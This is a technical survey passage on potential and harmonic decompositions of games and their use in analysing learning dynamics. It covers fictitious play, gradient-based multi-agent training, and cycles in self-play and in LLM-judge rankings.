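Candogan and colleagues also study log-linear learning, which they call logit response. The noise in the players' choices is τ = 1/β, where β is the strength of their response to payoffs. In a potential game, the long-run probability of each profile is proportional to e^(φ/τ). In a nearby game, the probability of any profile differs from its probability in the potential game by at most δ(h − 1)/τ. This bound becomes useless as the noise disappears, but players then spend almost all their time at profiles where the potential is within 4δ(h − 1) of its maximum.

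### Fictitious play

Under fictitious play, each player counts how often the others have used each action and chooses the best response to those frequencies. Play is usually said to converge if the frequencies approach an equilibrium, even if the actions keep changing. In matching pennies, for example, both players keep switching between heads and tails, but each shows heads about half the time in the long run.

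For games near a potential game, Candogan and colleagues obtain a bound that does not grow with the number of profiles. With M players, the potential eventually rises whenever some player could gain more than Mδ by deviating from the current frequencies. This is because using the wrong potential introduces an error of at most δ per player, so the gain exceeds the total error. The potential cannot rise forever, so the frequencies keep returning to the set where no player can gain much more than Mδ. If the game has finitely many equilibria and δ is small enough, the frequencies end up close to one of them.

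Chen and colleagues use the split to prove that fictitious play also converges in some games that are far from potential games. They consider two-player games that become zero-sum or common-interest once we rescale each player's payoffs and change the nonstrategic part. If we mix the potential and harmonic parts of such a game in any proportion, fictitious play converges in the resulting game.

Their example shows why. Row's payoffs are 2Z and Column's are −3Z, where Z is a three-by-three table of numbers. Let W be what remains of Z after we remove the effects of each player's action alone. The interactions are then 2W and −3W. Their average, −½W, goes into the potential part for both players. The harmonic part contains the deviations from that average, which are 2½W for Row and −2½W for Column. If we give the potential part a weight of λ and the harmonic part a weight of 1 − λ, the interactions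 become

- Row: (2½ − 3λ)W
- Column: (−2½ + 2λ)W

For λ between 0 and 1, Column's coefficient is negative, while Row's is positive when λ is below 5/6 and negative when it is above. The game is therefore equivalent to a zero-sum game below 5/6 and to a common-interest game above it, and fictitious play converges in both cases. At exactly 5/6, Row's incentives don't depend on Column's action, so Row settles on its best action and Column responds to it.

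Chen and colleagues ran fictitious play for 500,000 rounds at each of a series of λ values spaced 0.001 apart. The action frequencies are evenly mixed when λ is 0 and become concentrated on fewer actions as λ rises. They reach a pure equilibrium shortly before λ reaches 5/6, so behaviour does not change from mixed to pure at exactly the point where interests change from opposed to common.

In these mixtures, the two players' interactions are always multiples of the same table, as they are in every two-by-two game, where each interaction is a single number. This is not true of the Shapley game, where fictitious play can fail to settle even though the harmonic share is only ¼. The players' frequencies never settle if they start with different actions, but if they start with the same action, they keep matching each other and the frequencies approach an even mix. So for fictitious play, how the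 two interactions are related can matter more than how much energy is in each part.

### Vehicles that bid for priority

The main example in Lin and colleagues is a larger priority game in which eight vehicles meet at a junction, four turning left and four driving straight on. Each vehicle's path crosses those of four others, which makes 16 conflicts in total. A vehicle again loses 1 for each conflicting vehicle that goes ahead of it.

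Each of the 16 conflicts adds one unit of harmonic energy and one unit of potential energy. Each of the 48 pairs of conflicts that share a vehicle adds another unit of potential energy. The harmonic energy is therefore 16 and the potential energy is 64, so the harmonic share of the total is 1/5 for any number of priority levels.

Despite this harmonic part, any sequence of strictly improving moves ends. Raising its claim never puts more vehicles ahead of a vehicle, so lowering its claim never helps it. Every strictly improving move therefore raises a claim. With eight vehicles and three levels, each vehicle can raise its claim at most twice, so there are at most 16 such moves. The same argument works for any set of conflicts and any tie-breaking rule. If ties are broken by a fixed order among the vehicles, all pure equilibria give the same order of service.

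Players who are willing to make moves that gain nothing can keep cycling where strict improvement would stop. In the two-vehicle junction game, strict improvement stops once both claims are high, but the vehicles can then lower them again without reducing their payoffs and complete the loop. Under log-linear learning, a vehicle that is indifferent between two claims chooses each half the time, so it keeps changing its claim.

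Along any edge, a move with a gain of g is e^(βg) times as likely as the reverse move, given each move's starting profile. The gains around the loop add up to 2 in one direction, so a full circuit that way is e^(2β) times as likely as the same circuit in reverse, or about 7.4 times as likely if β is 1. In a potential game, neither direction is favoured.

Two quantities from statistical physics describe such movement. The probability current along an edge is how often per revision, in the long run, play moves along the edge minus how often it moves back. Entropy production is the sum over edges of each current times the logarithm of the ratio of the forward frequency to the backward one. It measures how easily an observer could tell a recording of play from the same recording run backwards, and is zero if the two are statistically identical.

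Lin and colleagues prove that, when β is small and all N players revise equally often, with K actions each,

- current along an edge ≈ β × the harmonic part of its gain / (N·Kᴺ⁺¹)
- entropy production ≈ β² × harmonic energy / (N·Kᴺ⁺¹)

In the two-vehicle game, the current is about β/32 on each edge and the entropy production is about β²/16 per revision. These results hold for any finite game in which all players have the same number of actions. Lin and colleagues compared the second formula with exact calculations for 284 games, including 30 with random payoffs, and the largest error was 0.12%.

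By contrast, the long-run probability of each profile is proportional to e^(βφ) up to terms of order β². When players are weakly responsive, each combination of claims therefore occurs almost as often as it would in a potential game. We can detect the harmonic part only from the sequence of combinations.

Entropy production depends on harmonic energy, not on the harmonic share. Lin and colleagues compare four layouts for eight vehicles with three priority levels:

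| Layout | Conflicts | Harmonic share | Entropy production divided by β² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate pairs | 4 | 0.50 | 0.074 |
| A ring, in which each vehicle conflicts with two others | 8 | 0.33 | 0.148 |
| One vehicle that conflicts with all the others | 7 | 0.20 | 0.130 |
| The open junction | 16 | 0.20 | 0.296 |

The separate pairs have the highest share but the least circulation. The last two layouts have the same share, but the open junction produces more than twice as much entropy.

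### Learners that use ranks and learners that use sizes

A player who makes only improving moves needs to know which actions are better than the current one, but not by how much. So any change to the payoffs that preserves each player's ranking of its actions leaves the improving moves unchanged. Log-linear learning and exponential weights respond to the size of each gain, which the split also measures. Fictitious play lies between these cases. Candogan and colleagues point out that multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive constant doesn't affect fictitious play or improving moves, but does affect log-linear learning.

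In priority games, changing the sizes of the payoffs can change the harmonic share a lot without changing the direction in which players move to improve. Suppose eight vehicles all conflict with one another and can claim any priority level between 0 and 1. The harmonic share is 0.125 if each place further back in the queue lowers a vehicle's payoff by the same amount, 0.140 if the loss grows with the square of the number of vehicles ahead, and 0.353 if only the first place is worth anything. In all three cases, a vehicle can strictly improve its payoff only by raising its claim.

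Log-linear learners become more like rank-based learners as β grows. At the eight-vehicle junction with three levels, the measured entropy production is 99% of the predicted value when β is 0.1, 42% when β is 1 and 3% when β is 8. Over the same range, the proportion of time spent at pure equilibria rises from about 0.1% to about 65%. When β is 8, vehicles still leave these equilibria, mainly through moves that don't change their own payoff, because a move that lowers a vehicle's payoff by 1 is about 3,000 times less likely than one that leaves it unchanged.

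## Rotation in agents trained by gradient descent

The games so far have had finite lists of actions. A neural network instead has parameters, which training repeatedly adjusts in the direction that most improves the network's objective. When several networks train together and each objective depends on the others' parameters, they play a differentiable game. Player i controls a parameter vector wᵢ and receives a twice-differentiable payoff uᵢ(w₁, …, wₙ). One example is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces artificial data and a discriminator tries to distinguish it from real data.

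The joint gradient lists each player's gradient with respect to its own parameters:

g = (∂u₁/∂w₁, …, ∂uₙ/∂wₙ)

In simultaneous gradient ascent, all players move along g at once. With a single objective, gradient methods reach a local optimum under broad conditions. That guarantee fails here because g is usually not the gradient of any one function.

### Splitting the matrix of derivatives

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, look at how g changes from point to point. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of g, whose entry in row p and column q is the rate at which the p-th gradient changes with the q-th parameter. Like any square matrix, J is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric matrix:

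S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and A = (J − Jᵀ)/2

A game is a potential game if A is zero everywhere. If S is zero everywhere, Balduzzi and colleagues call the game Hamiltonian, after a formulation of classical mechanics. In continuous time, learning in such a game keeps the length of g constant, as a frictionless system conserves energy. Their players reduce losses, so the signs here are reversed to fit payoffs.

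In the two-by-two case, let x and y be the players' average actions, which lie between −1 and 1 when they randomise. Then g = (a₁ + k₁y, a₂ + k₂x). Both off-diagonal entries of S are (k₁ + k₂)/2, those of A are (k₁ − k₂)/2 and its negative, and the diagonal entries of both matrices are zero. So A is zero exactly when the harmonic energy is zero.

The own effects a₁ and a₂ no longer appear in J, however, and in the button game J is zero. The junction game is Hamiltonian, although its harmonic share is only ½. On an unbounded plane, own effects only move the centre of the rotation. In the junction game, they move it to a corner of the square of mixed strategies, so the strategies have no room to circle around it.

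### The xy game

Suppose one player chooses a real number x to maximise xy and the other chooses a real number y to minimise it. The joint gradient is (y, −x), which is always at right angles to the line from the origin to (x, y), so players who follow it in continuous time circle the origin forever.

With a step size of s, they move from (x, y) to (x + sy, y − sx). The new squared distance from the origin is

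(x + sy)² + (y − sx)² = (1 + s²)(x² + y²),

so each step multiplies the distance by √(1 + s²). If s is 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step, by 64% after 100 steps and 145-fold after 1,000. This is the same outward drift as in matching pennies, except that there are no edges to stop it.

Symplectic gradient adjustment, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, adds a correction built from A. The players move along

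g + λAg,

where λ sets the strength of the correction. In the xy game, Ag is (−x, −y), which points straight at the origin. Each step now multiplies the distance by √((1 − λs)² + s²). With λ = 1 and s = 0.1, this is about 0.91, and after 100 steps the players are 20,000 times closer to the origin than when they started.

Computing Ag takes about as much computation as two more passes of backpropagation, the standard method for calculating gradients. The correction doesn't require writing out J, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters.

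*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) explains why the correction uses only A. An earlier method, consensus optimisation, uses the whole of J and can lead players to the worst outcome even when their interests agree. Suppose both players receive a payoff of κ(x² + y²)/2, with κ > 0, so that the origin is the worst point for both. If λ is above 1/κ, consensus optimisation moves them to the origin. Symplectic gradient adjustment leaves their updates unchanged, because A is zero in any potential game.

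The adjustment also leaves the resting points of learning unchanged. The matrix that turns g into g + λAg is always invertible, so the adjusted update is zero only where g is zero. The adjustment can change which resting points attract the players. Letcher and colleagues prove that the adjusted update converges to any stable resting point if the players start close enough to it, the steps are small enough, and λ is positive but below 4 divided by the spread of S's eigenvalues. They call a resting point stable if J is invertible and S has no positive eigenvalue there.

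A stable resting point need not be even a local equilibrium. Suppose the first player gets −x³ − xy and the second gets xy. The origin is stable, but the first player could gain 0.001 by moving alone to x = −0.1. Letcher and colleagues accept this because the rotation would soon leave the deviating player worse off. An equilibrium can also be unstable. If both players get xy, the origin is an equilibrium because neither can change xy while the other stays at 0, but it is unstable, and both would gain if they moved in the same direction.

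A positive λ can also attract players to a bad point. In another of their examples, the first player gets εx²/2 + xy and the second gets εy²/2 − xy, where ε is small. At the origin, each player's choice is the worst possible given the other's. Plain learning moves away from the origin, but the adjusted version converges to it if λ is larger than ε and the steps are small. Letcher and colleagues therefore check whether g shrinks or grows as the players follow it. If it grows, plain learning is leaving a resting point, so they choose the sign of λ that makes the adjustment push away too.

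The adjustment can also move a player against its own gradient. At x = 1 and y = 0.1 in the xy game, the maximiser's gradient points towards higher x, but with λ = 1 the correction outweighs it, so the maximiser lowers x and reduces its payoff. Calculating the correction requires derivatives of the opponent's payoff. A developer who trains both networks can supply them, but separately owned agents may have neither these derivatives nor a reason to use them.

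The original experiments were small. In one, a GAN was trained to reproduce a two-dimensional mixture of 16 Gaussian clusters. Simultaneous gradient descent failed completely, while the adjusted version converged rapidly and did slightly better when it also chose the sign of λ. In another, the data were spread equally in 75 dimensions. An ordinary GAN learned the spread in only one dimension, while the adjusted GAN learned it approximately in all 75. Letcher and colleagues also compared the method with a form of optimistic learning in two- and four-player games, and the adjusted method converged over a much wider range of step sizes. These results from 2018 and 2019 show that correcting rotation can make training succeed on simple problems, but they don't show how well the method works in today's much larger systems.

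### A split at a point and a split over the whole space

We can split J into S and A at every point, but in general we cannot write g as the sum of a potential game's joint gradient and a Hamiltonian game's. Legacci and colleagues explain in their paper on the geometric decomposition that S and A therefore should not be read as the potential and harmonic parts of a differentiable game.

The reason is that usually no single Hamiltonian game has the same matrix A as the original game at every point. If the matrix of derivatives is antisymmetric everywhere, it must be constant, so every Hamiltonian game has a linear joint gradient. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (Zhou, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which A is not constant. The players receive xy and −xy − x³y, so g = (y, −x − x³), and the upper entry of A is 1 + 3x²/2. Because this entry varies with x, no Hamiltonian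 game has these matrices. Play still circles along curves on which x²/2 + x⁴/4 + y²/2 is constant.

The split at a point also depends on how we parameterize the players' strategies. Matching pennies is Hamiltonian if the parameters are probabilities. If they are log-odds, as in most neural networks that choose between actions, the same game has a nonzero S away from the centre.

A Hodge split finds the function Φ whose gradient is closest on average to the whole joint gradient g. Candogan and colleagues use the same approach for the gains along the edges of a finite game's graph. The game determines that graph, but in a continuous space the analyst has to make several choices.

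Zhou and colleagues prove that, for games on an unbounded space, g is the sum of a potential part and a remainder with zero or nearly zero divergence, which they call the vector potential part. There is no harmonic part in the strict sense, because harmonic flows need holes to circulate around and an unbounded space has none. The graph of matching pennies is a square with such a hole in the middle. Mixed strategies fill the hole, so the harmonic flow on the graph becomes an ordinary rotation with curl.

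Their theorem requires the squared size of g to have a finite total over the whole space, which excludes even the xy game. Legacci and colleagues note that the usual form of Helmholtz's theorem similarly requires g to shrink quickly far from the origin. Without such a condition, the two parts can overlap. For example, Zhou and colleagues use g = (y, x) to show that learners with zero divergence can run off to infinity. But this g is also the gradient of xy, so it describes two players with the same payoff who keep making each other better off. In another of their examples, the players receive x² and −y², and the divergence is again zero even though neither player affects the other.

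Zero divergence is weak evidence of conflict. Legacci and colleagues point out that if players of a finite game follow ordinary gradients on their probabilities, the divergence inside the strategy space is zero in every game, including every potential game. This is because an action's payoff doesn't depend on the player's own probabilities, so the diagonal of J is always zero. Under the replicator dynamics, however, the divergence is zero only in harmonic games.

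On a bounded region, the split depends on the shape of the boundary. In the xy game, the best Φ fitted to points spread evenly over a disc around the origin is constant, so the remainder contains all the energy. Over a square, the remainder contains 84% of the energy, because the rotation crosses the square's edges and a potential can reproduce some of that movement. A is the same matrix at every point in both cases.

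The sampling weights matter even more. Suppose x and y are independent and normally distributed around zero, but y has three times the standard deviation of x. The maximiser's gradient is y and the minimiser's is −x, so the maximiser's gradient is usually larger and counts for more in the fit. The best-fitting potential is 0.8xy, which leaves only 36% of the energy in the remainder. The remainder had the same share in matching pennies when Row made 90% of the revisions, because one player's gains also dominated that fit.

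Finally, we have to choose a metric, which defines the length of a step in each parameter. If both players receive xy, their interests are identical. Yet the remainder contains 25% of the energy if x and y have equal spread and the metric weights squared changes in one player's parameter three times as heavily as the other's. Choosing a metric therefore requires comparing the players' parameters, which raises the same problem as comparing their payoff units.

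### Training on the potential part alone

Zhang, Imani and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning*, remove the remainder from training altogether. Their method, Hodge-Projected Multi-agent Learning, takes the update that a standard algorithm proposes for all agents and replaces it with the closest gradient of a single function Φ. With the ordinary metric, it chooses Φ to minimise the average of

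‖g − ∇Φ‖²

over parameter settings that the agents have recently visited. It then moves the agents along ∇Φ. Zhang and colleagues state that the result depends on both the metric and the sampling distribution.

They compute this in two ways. The graph version treats each sampled setting as a node, connects it to its four nearest neighbours and estimates how strongly the proposed update pushes along each edge. It then finds the best-fitting potential by the same least-squares calculation as for a finite game and converts the differences in potential back into an update. The neural version trains a network to output Φ and differentiates that output.

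The graph version's formula builds the update entirely from differences between the current parameters and those of neighbouring samples. With four neighbours or a few more, these differences cover only a handful of the many directions in which a network can move, so the method discards much more than rotation.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on small games and on flows with a known potential part, where it removed most of the circulation. They then tested it on ten scenarios from Melting Pot, a collection of simulated environments involving coordination and social dilemmas. The baseline was MAPPO, a widely used algorithm in which agents act separately but share information during training. They trained agents with each method for 10 million steps per scenario, with five random seeds. The table shows normalised returns as percentages.

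| Scenario | MAPPO | Graph projection | Neural projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination, repeated | 53.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated | 61.6 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| Cooking in a crowded kitchen | 42.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Cooking in a figure-eight kitchen | 100.0 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
| Average of all ten | 78.1 | 98.7 | 98.2 |

These gains are large on this scale, but a gap of 40 points could be a small difference in actual reward. In every scenario at least one method scores 100 and at least one scores 0, which suggests that the scores measure position between the worst and best methods tested. Some results also vary widely between seeds, with a standard error of 30.9 for MAPPO in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 25.9 for the graph version in Clean Up, a scenario about maintaining a shared resource.

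It is also unclear whether removing rotation caused the gains. On the three scenarios that Zhang and colleagues feature, the remainder's average energy was 0.074 for the graph version and 411 for the neural version. The energies may not be on the same scale, but this more than 5,000-fold difference had little visible connection with performance. Fitting one function to many noisy updates also averages out some of the noise, which could have produced gains. A useful control would smooth the updates similarly without forcing them to follow a potential.

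A purely cooperative team can also have a remainder. Zhang and colleagues note that a shared reward removes it only if the combined update is the exact gradient of that reward. If each agent uses its own approximation, the combined update may not be the gradient of any single function. The remainder is then a flaw in the training method, and discarding it may help the team.

### What the agents give up

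Discarding the remainder changes the game when the remainder reflects real differences in what the agents want. Symplectic gradient adjustment keeps the game's original resting points, while projection replaces them with those of Φ, where some agents may still gain by changing their strategies.

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how strong those reasons can be. They measure the gap, which adds up what each agent could gain by moving alone if its payoff continued to change at its current rate. At the best point found in T steps of exact projected learning,

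gap ≤ C/√T + Dε,

where C is a constant, D is the greatest distance between two points in the strategy space and ε is the greatest size of the remainder. More training shrinks the first term but not the second.

Matching pennies has no potential part under the split of Candogan and colleagues. Agents that follow only the potential part therefore never change their strategies, so their behavior is stable only because they aren't learning. If both coins start on heads, Column keeps losing 1 per round, although switching to tails would raise its payoff by 2. The theorem allows this outcome because the term Dε equals 4 here.

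Projection can even make an agent act against its own objective. With the uneven sampling described above, the closest potential to the xy game was 0.8xy. Both agents try to raise xy, including the one whose aim is to lower it. That agent's payoff falls without limit as its opponent's grows, while Φ rises steadily and training appears to be going well. An agent's owner would have no reason to accept such an update rule, and an agent free to choose its own updates would abandon it.

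The potential part also does not lead to better outcomes for the group. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is already a potential game, so exact projection leaves the agents' updates unchanged and they still learn to defect. The better scores in the repeated version must come from something else, such as the richer strategies that repetition allows or the smoothing of noisy updates.

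## Cyclic strength in self-play

In self-play, an agent improves by playing against copies of itself. Each time it learns to beat the current copy, the improved version becomes the next opponent, so the opponent is always about as skilled as the learner. Programs trained this way play chess and Go better than any human.

However, each round of training rewards only wins against the latest version. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo et al., 2019) points out that this leads to steady progress only if beating the latest version implies beating all the earlier ones. Suppose the game is rock-paper-scissors and version 1 always plays rock. Version 2 learns to play paper, and version 3 learns to play scissors. Version 3 beats version 2 but loses to version 1, and version 4 plays rock again. Every version beats the one before it, but the agent never gets stronger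 because it forgets how to beat older versions as it learns to beat the newest.

We can treat this as a game in which each action is a whole trained agent. Two players each enter one agent in a match, and the results between agents form the payoff table.

### Splitting a table of results

Let A(v, w) be agent v's average result against agent w, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so that A(w, v) = −A(v, w). Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, split such tables as follows:

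A(v, w) = r(v) − r(w) + C(v, w)

The rating r(v) is v's average result against all agents in the table, counting 0 against itself. The remainder C averages zero in every row, so an agent's gains against some opponents in C equal its losses against others. The 2019 paper calls the rating difference "transitive" and the remainder "cyclic".

This is the same split as before. If Row enters v and Column enters w, their payoffs are

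- Row: r(v) − r(w) + C(v, w)
- Column: r(w) − r(v) − C(v, w)

The function r(v) + r(w) is a potential for the rating terms, because when Row switches from v to v′, the function and Row's payoff from those terms both change by r(v′) − r(v). Row can't affect −r(w) and Column can't affect −r(v), so these two terms are nonstrategic. If there are n agents, Row's gains in C from switching to each of the others add up to −nC(v, w), because every column of C sums to zero. Column's gains add up to nC(v, w). The two totals cancel at every profile, so C is harmonic. Because a game has only one such split, C is the harmonic part.

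The two ways of measuring the cyclic share differ. Let T be the sum of (r(v) − r(w))² over all pairs of agents, and K the sum of C(v, w)². The cyclic share of the table is K/(K + T), while the harmonic share of the game is 2K/(2K + T). The harmonic share gives ratings less weight because the opponent's rating is nonstrategic and does not affect the incentive flow.

### Rock, paper, scissors and a champion

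Suppose a fourth agent, the champion, beats the other three.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Champion | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −¼ |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −¼ |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −¼ |
| **Champion** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ¾ |

The champion's rating is 1 higher than the others', which fully explains its three wins. The other three agents have equal ratings, so their results against one another go entirely into the remainder. T and K are both 3, so the cyclic share of the table is ½ and the harmonic share is ⅔.

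Both players enter the champion in the only equilibrium, even though the harmonic part is large. But self-play that starts from rock may take a long time to reach that equilibrium, because paper and the champion both beat rock by 1, so training against rock gives no reason to prefer the champion over paper.

Duplicates distort the ratings, just as they distort the split of matching pennies. Listing rock ten times raises paper's rating from −¼ to 8/13. To avoid this, Balduzzi and colleagues propose in the 2018 paper rating agents by their results against an equilibrium mixture of the agents in the table. Here that mixture is the champion alone, so extra copies of rock don't change the ratings.

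### Strength can be transitive without being additive

A game can leave a remainder without containing a cycle. Results are usually called transitive if a beats c whenever a beats b and b beats c. For the split to leave no remainder, the margins must also add up, so that a's margin over c equals a's margin over b plus b's margin over c. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) illustrates the difference with a family of three-player examples. Suppose player 1 wins 60% of its games against each of the others, and player 2 wins 90% of its games against player 3. Player 1 beats both others and player 2 beats player 3, so there is no cycle, but the harmonic share is still 0.46.

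The ratings even put the players in the wrong order. If all pairs play equally often, player 2 wins 65% of its games and player 1 only 60%, so player 2 gets the higher rating. The same happens in the Elo system used in chess, which predicts the odds of winning from the difference between two ratings. Bertrand and colleagues instead give each player two numbers, a strength and a consistency. A player with low consistency wins close to 50% of its games against everyone, so player 1 can be the strongest without winning much more than half its games.

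*Alpha-Kitten* (2026) reports a similar discrepancy among agents trained to play the card game Exploding Kittens. The agent with the most wins is not the one that beats the most opponents. Some agents beat weak opponents by wide margins, while others narrowly beat everyone.

Even a perfect ranking has a harmonic part. If the better of two agents always wins, a table of n agents has a harmonic share of (n − 2)/(2n − 1), which is 0.42 for ten agents and approaches ½ as n grows. The harmonic part would vanish only if the margins added up, so that the best agent beat the worst by more than it beat the second best. This is impossible here because both margins are already 1, the maximum.

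Changing the scale can remove some of this remainder. Suppose a beats b and b beats c with odds of 9 to 1, and a beats c with odds of 81 to 1. The logarithms of the odds add up exactly, so their remainder is zero, but the average results give a harmonic share of 0.11. Balduzzi and colleagues use log-odds in the 2018 paper for this reason. But log-odds don't help with Bertrand and colleagues' example, and they are infinite if one agent always wins. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) explains that the problem is general, because whether results are transitive depends only on who beats whom, and these decompositions don't preserve that.

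All the games in the next table are zero-sum.

| Game | Is there a cycle? | Harmonic share |
|---|---|---|
| Every result equals a difference in ratings | No | 0 |
| Ten agents, and the better one always wins | No | 0.42 |
| Rock, paper, scissors and a champion | Yes | 0.67 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | Yes | 1 |

The players' interests are directly opposed in all four games. The index of Demuynck and colleagues is 1 in each, but the harmonic share ranges from 0 to 1. In such games, the harmonic share measures how poorly a single rating per agent explains the results. It can be high because agents beat each other in a cycle or because winning margins don't add up across pairings, and neither increases the conflict between the players.

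### Cycles in real games

Strong programs can beat one another in a cycle. The 2018 paper by Balduzzi and colleagues includes an older Go program called Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one using a value network and the other a policy network. The value version won 70% of its games against the policy version, the policy version won all of its games against Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the value version. The harmonic share for these three programs is 0.83. Elo ratings fitted to a larger set of eight programs predict the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. Adding two numbers per program to describe the cyclic part corrects both errors.

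Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that cycles are most common among agents of medium skill. Very weak agents lose to almost everyone and very strong ones beat almost everyone, while those in between have many styles that counter one another. A plot of the game with skill as height and the amount of cycling as width looks like a spinning top.

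They tested this on eight small board games, including Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and on StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies in real time. For each board game, they created about 1,000 agents by varying how far a search algorithm looked ahead, and included some agents that tried to lose. They then computed an equilibrium of the full table, grouped the agents played in it into a cluster, removed them, and repeated this with the rest. A large cluster means that many agents of similar strength counter one another. In the four-agent example, the champion forms the first cluster and the other three form the second. In a perfect ranking, every cluster contains one agent, so uneven margins aren't counted as cycles.

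The clusters were largest at middling strength in all nine games, but not in Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields, where they kept growing with skill. Large clusters do not necessarily reflect different styles, however. Czarnecki and colleagues find that adding random noise to a game with pure Elo ratings also makes clusters grow. Many of their agents differ only in the random seed that chooses a move when the search finds no answer, so some of the cycles may be accidental. Czarnecki and colleagues also caution that the shape for StarCraft may reflect the training more than the game, because those agents came from a process in which new agents learned to beat old ones.

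Human games show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) used more than a billion online games and found the most cycles at ratings between 1300 and 1700. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same spinning-top shape in over 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. It also reports a cycle among successive versions of a program trained by self-play.

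The chess result is weaker than one would expect from the number of games. Sanjaya and colleagues treat each range of ratings as one strategy, so a cycle means, for example, that three rating groups beat each other in a circle, rather than three styles of play. Neighbouring groups are almost evenly matched, so chance can decide which one comes out ahead. Where two groups never met, the study used the result Elo predicts, which makes cycles harder to find at ratings with few players.

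Bertrand and colleagues analysed 4.7 million chess games between stronger players, with one rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. Among pairs with more than 80 games, the main component of the results was fully transitive. StarCraft results were less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games. The chess result fits the narrow upper end of the spinning top. However, the method classifies a game by its largest component, so smaller cycles could remain. Results also became more transitive as the number of games per pair rose, which suggests that some apparent cycles in sparser data are noise.

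### Training against past versions

The usual remedy for forgetting is to keep old versions as opponents. In fictitious self-play, the agent learns to beat an even mixture of all previous versions. Against an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors, each of the three averages 0 and only the champion wins, so a learner that could cycle against a single opponent now has an incentive to leave the cycle.

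Choosing opponents evenly wastes many games on ones that are far too weak, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes. Prioritised fictitious self-play therefore selects difficult opponents more often. In *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, the agent plays 80% of its games against its current version and the rest against saved versions. Each saved version has a weight of √(1 − win rate), based on the agent's win rate against it, so a version that the agent never beats is chosen twice as often as one that it beats 75% of the time.

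The best-known example is AlphaStar, which reached the top league of human StarCraft II players. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained it in a league that produced almost 900 agents over 44 days (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). The main agents played against past versions and one another. Other agents, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league.

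A smaller experiment with one map and one match-up measured forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. This rate was 46% for plain self-play and about 70% for methods that also used past versions. Plain self-play still earned a high Elo rating, which shows that an average can hide a weakness against particular opponents.

The number of past versions needed depends on the game. Czarnecki and colleagues simulated training on their tables, starting with a population of the weakest agents. At each step they replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but almost all populations above a critical size reached the strongest agents. In a purely cyclic game, no population was large enough. Sanjaya and colleagues repeated the simulation with their chess data and found that populations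 of 50 or more converged. These simulations choose from a fixed list of agents, so they give little evidence about how hard it is to discover a new strategy.

Fixing an agent's weaknesses can also make a population less diverse. If rock trains against paper, which beats it, rock becomes more like scissors. In the 2019 paper, Balduzzi and colleagues instead train each agent against the opponents it already beats or ties, weighted by how often an equilibrium uses them. In Blotto and a similar game, this produced stronger populations than training against an even mixture or an equilibrium mixture, and plain self-play did worst. But self-play was at a disadvantage because it kept only its final agent. When it kept every version, it slightly outperformed both mixture methods in Blotto but still did worst in the other game.

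### Language models

Evidence about cycles in language-model self-play is still indirect. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes several methods that train language models by self-play in games. It warns that the resulting skill can fail when the opponents change, and calls for tests against whole populations that could reveal cycles. Some systems already use past opponents. In Digital Red Queen, described in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026), language models write small programs that fight for survival in a simulated computer, and each new program competes against all previous winners.

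In *TextCraft* (2026), language models play a strategy game using a written handbook, which is revised after games against one or more scripted bots. Each handbook describes how to counter the units that its training opponent used, and only some of these counters work against other opponents. The bots never change, so this is not self-play, but self-play against only the latest opponent carries the same risk of learning counters that fail against others.

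Researchers have measured cycles more directly in rankings of language models. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked one model to judge which of two others had answered an instruction better. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences among three models formed a cycle on 4% of instructions when the models differed clearly in quality, and on 8% when they were similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21% to 23% for every set of models. Three independent coin tosses would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so the weaker judge may have barely distinguished between the answers. Both judges are now old, but *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarises later studies that also find cycles to be common, especially with weaker judges.

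The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions. Among 20 models, they found no case where a beat b, b beat c and c beat a. The ranking still depended on which model served as the common opponent, because a's margin over b plus b's margin over c did not generally equal a's margin over c. In Bertrand and colleagues' example, player 2 likewise looks better than player 1 if we compare only their results against player 3. When Xu and colleagues compared every model with every other and then fitted ratings, the rank correlation with human votes rose from 95.0% to 96.4%.

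Allowing for cycles doesn't automatically improve predictions of preferences either. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) compares a model that gives each answer a single score with one that can represent cycles. On a standard benchmark, versions built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model predicted preferences correctly 70.10% and 70.08% of the time, respectively. The paper reports better results from combining a score with a separate cyclic part.

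In all these comparisons, each model answers the instruction on its own, so a cycle in the ranking reflects the judge's preferences, not a conflict between the models.

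## Estimating the measure for trained agents

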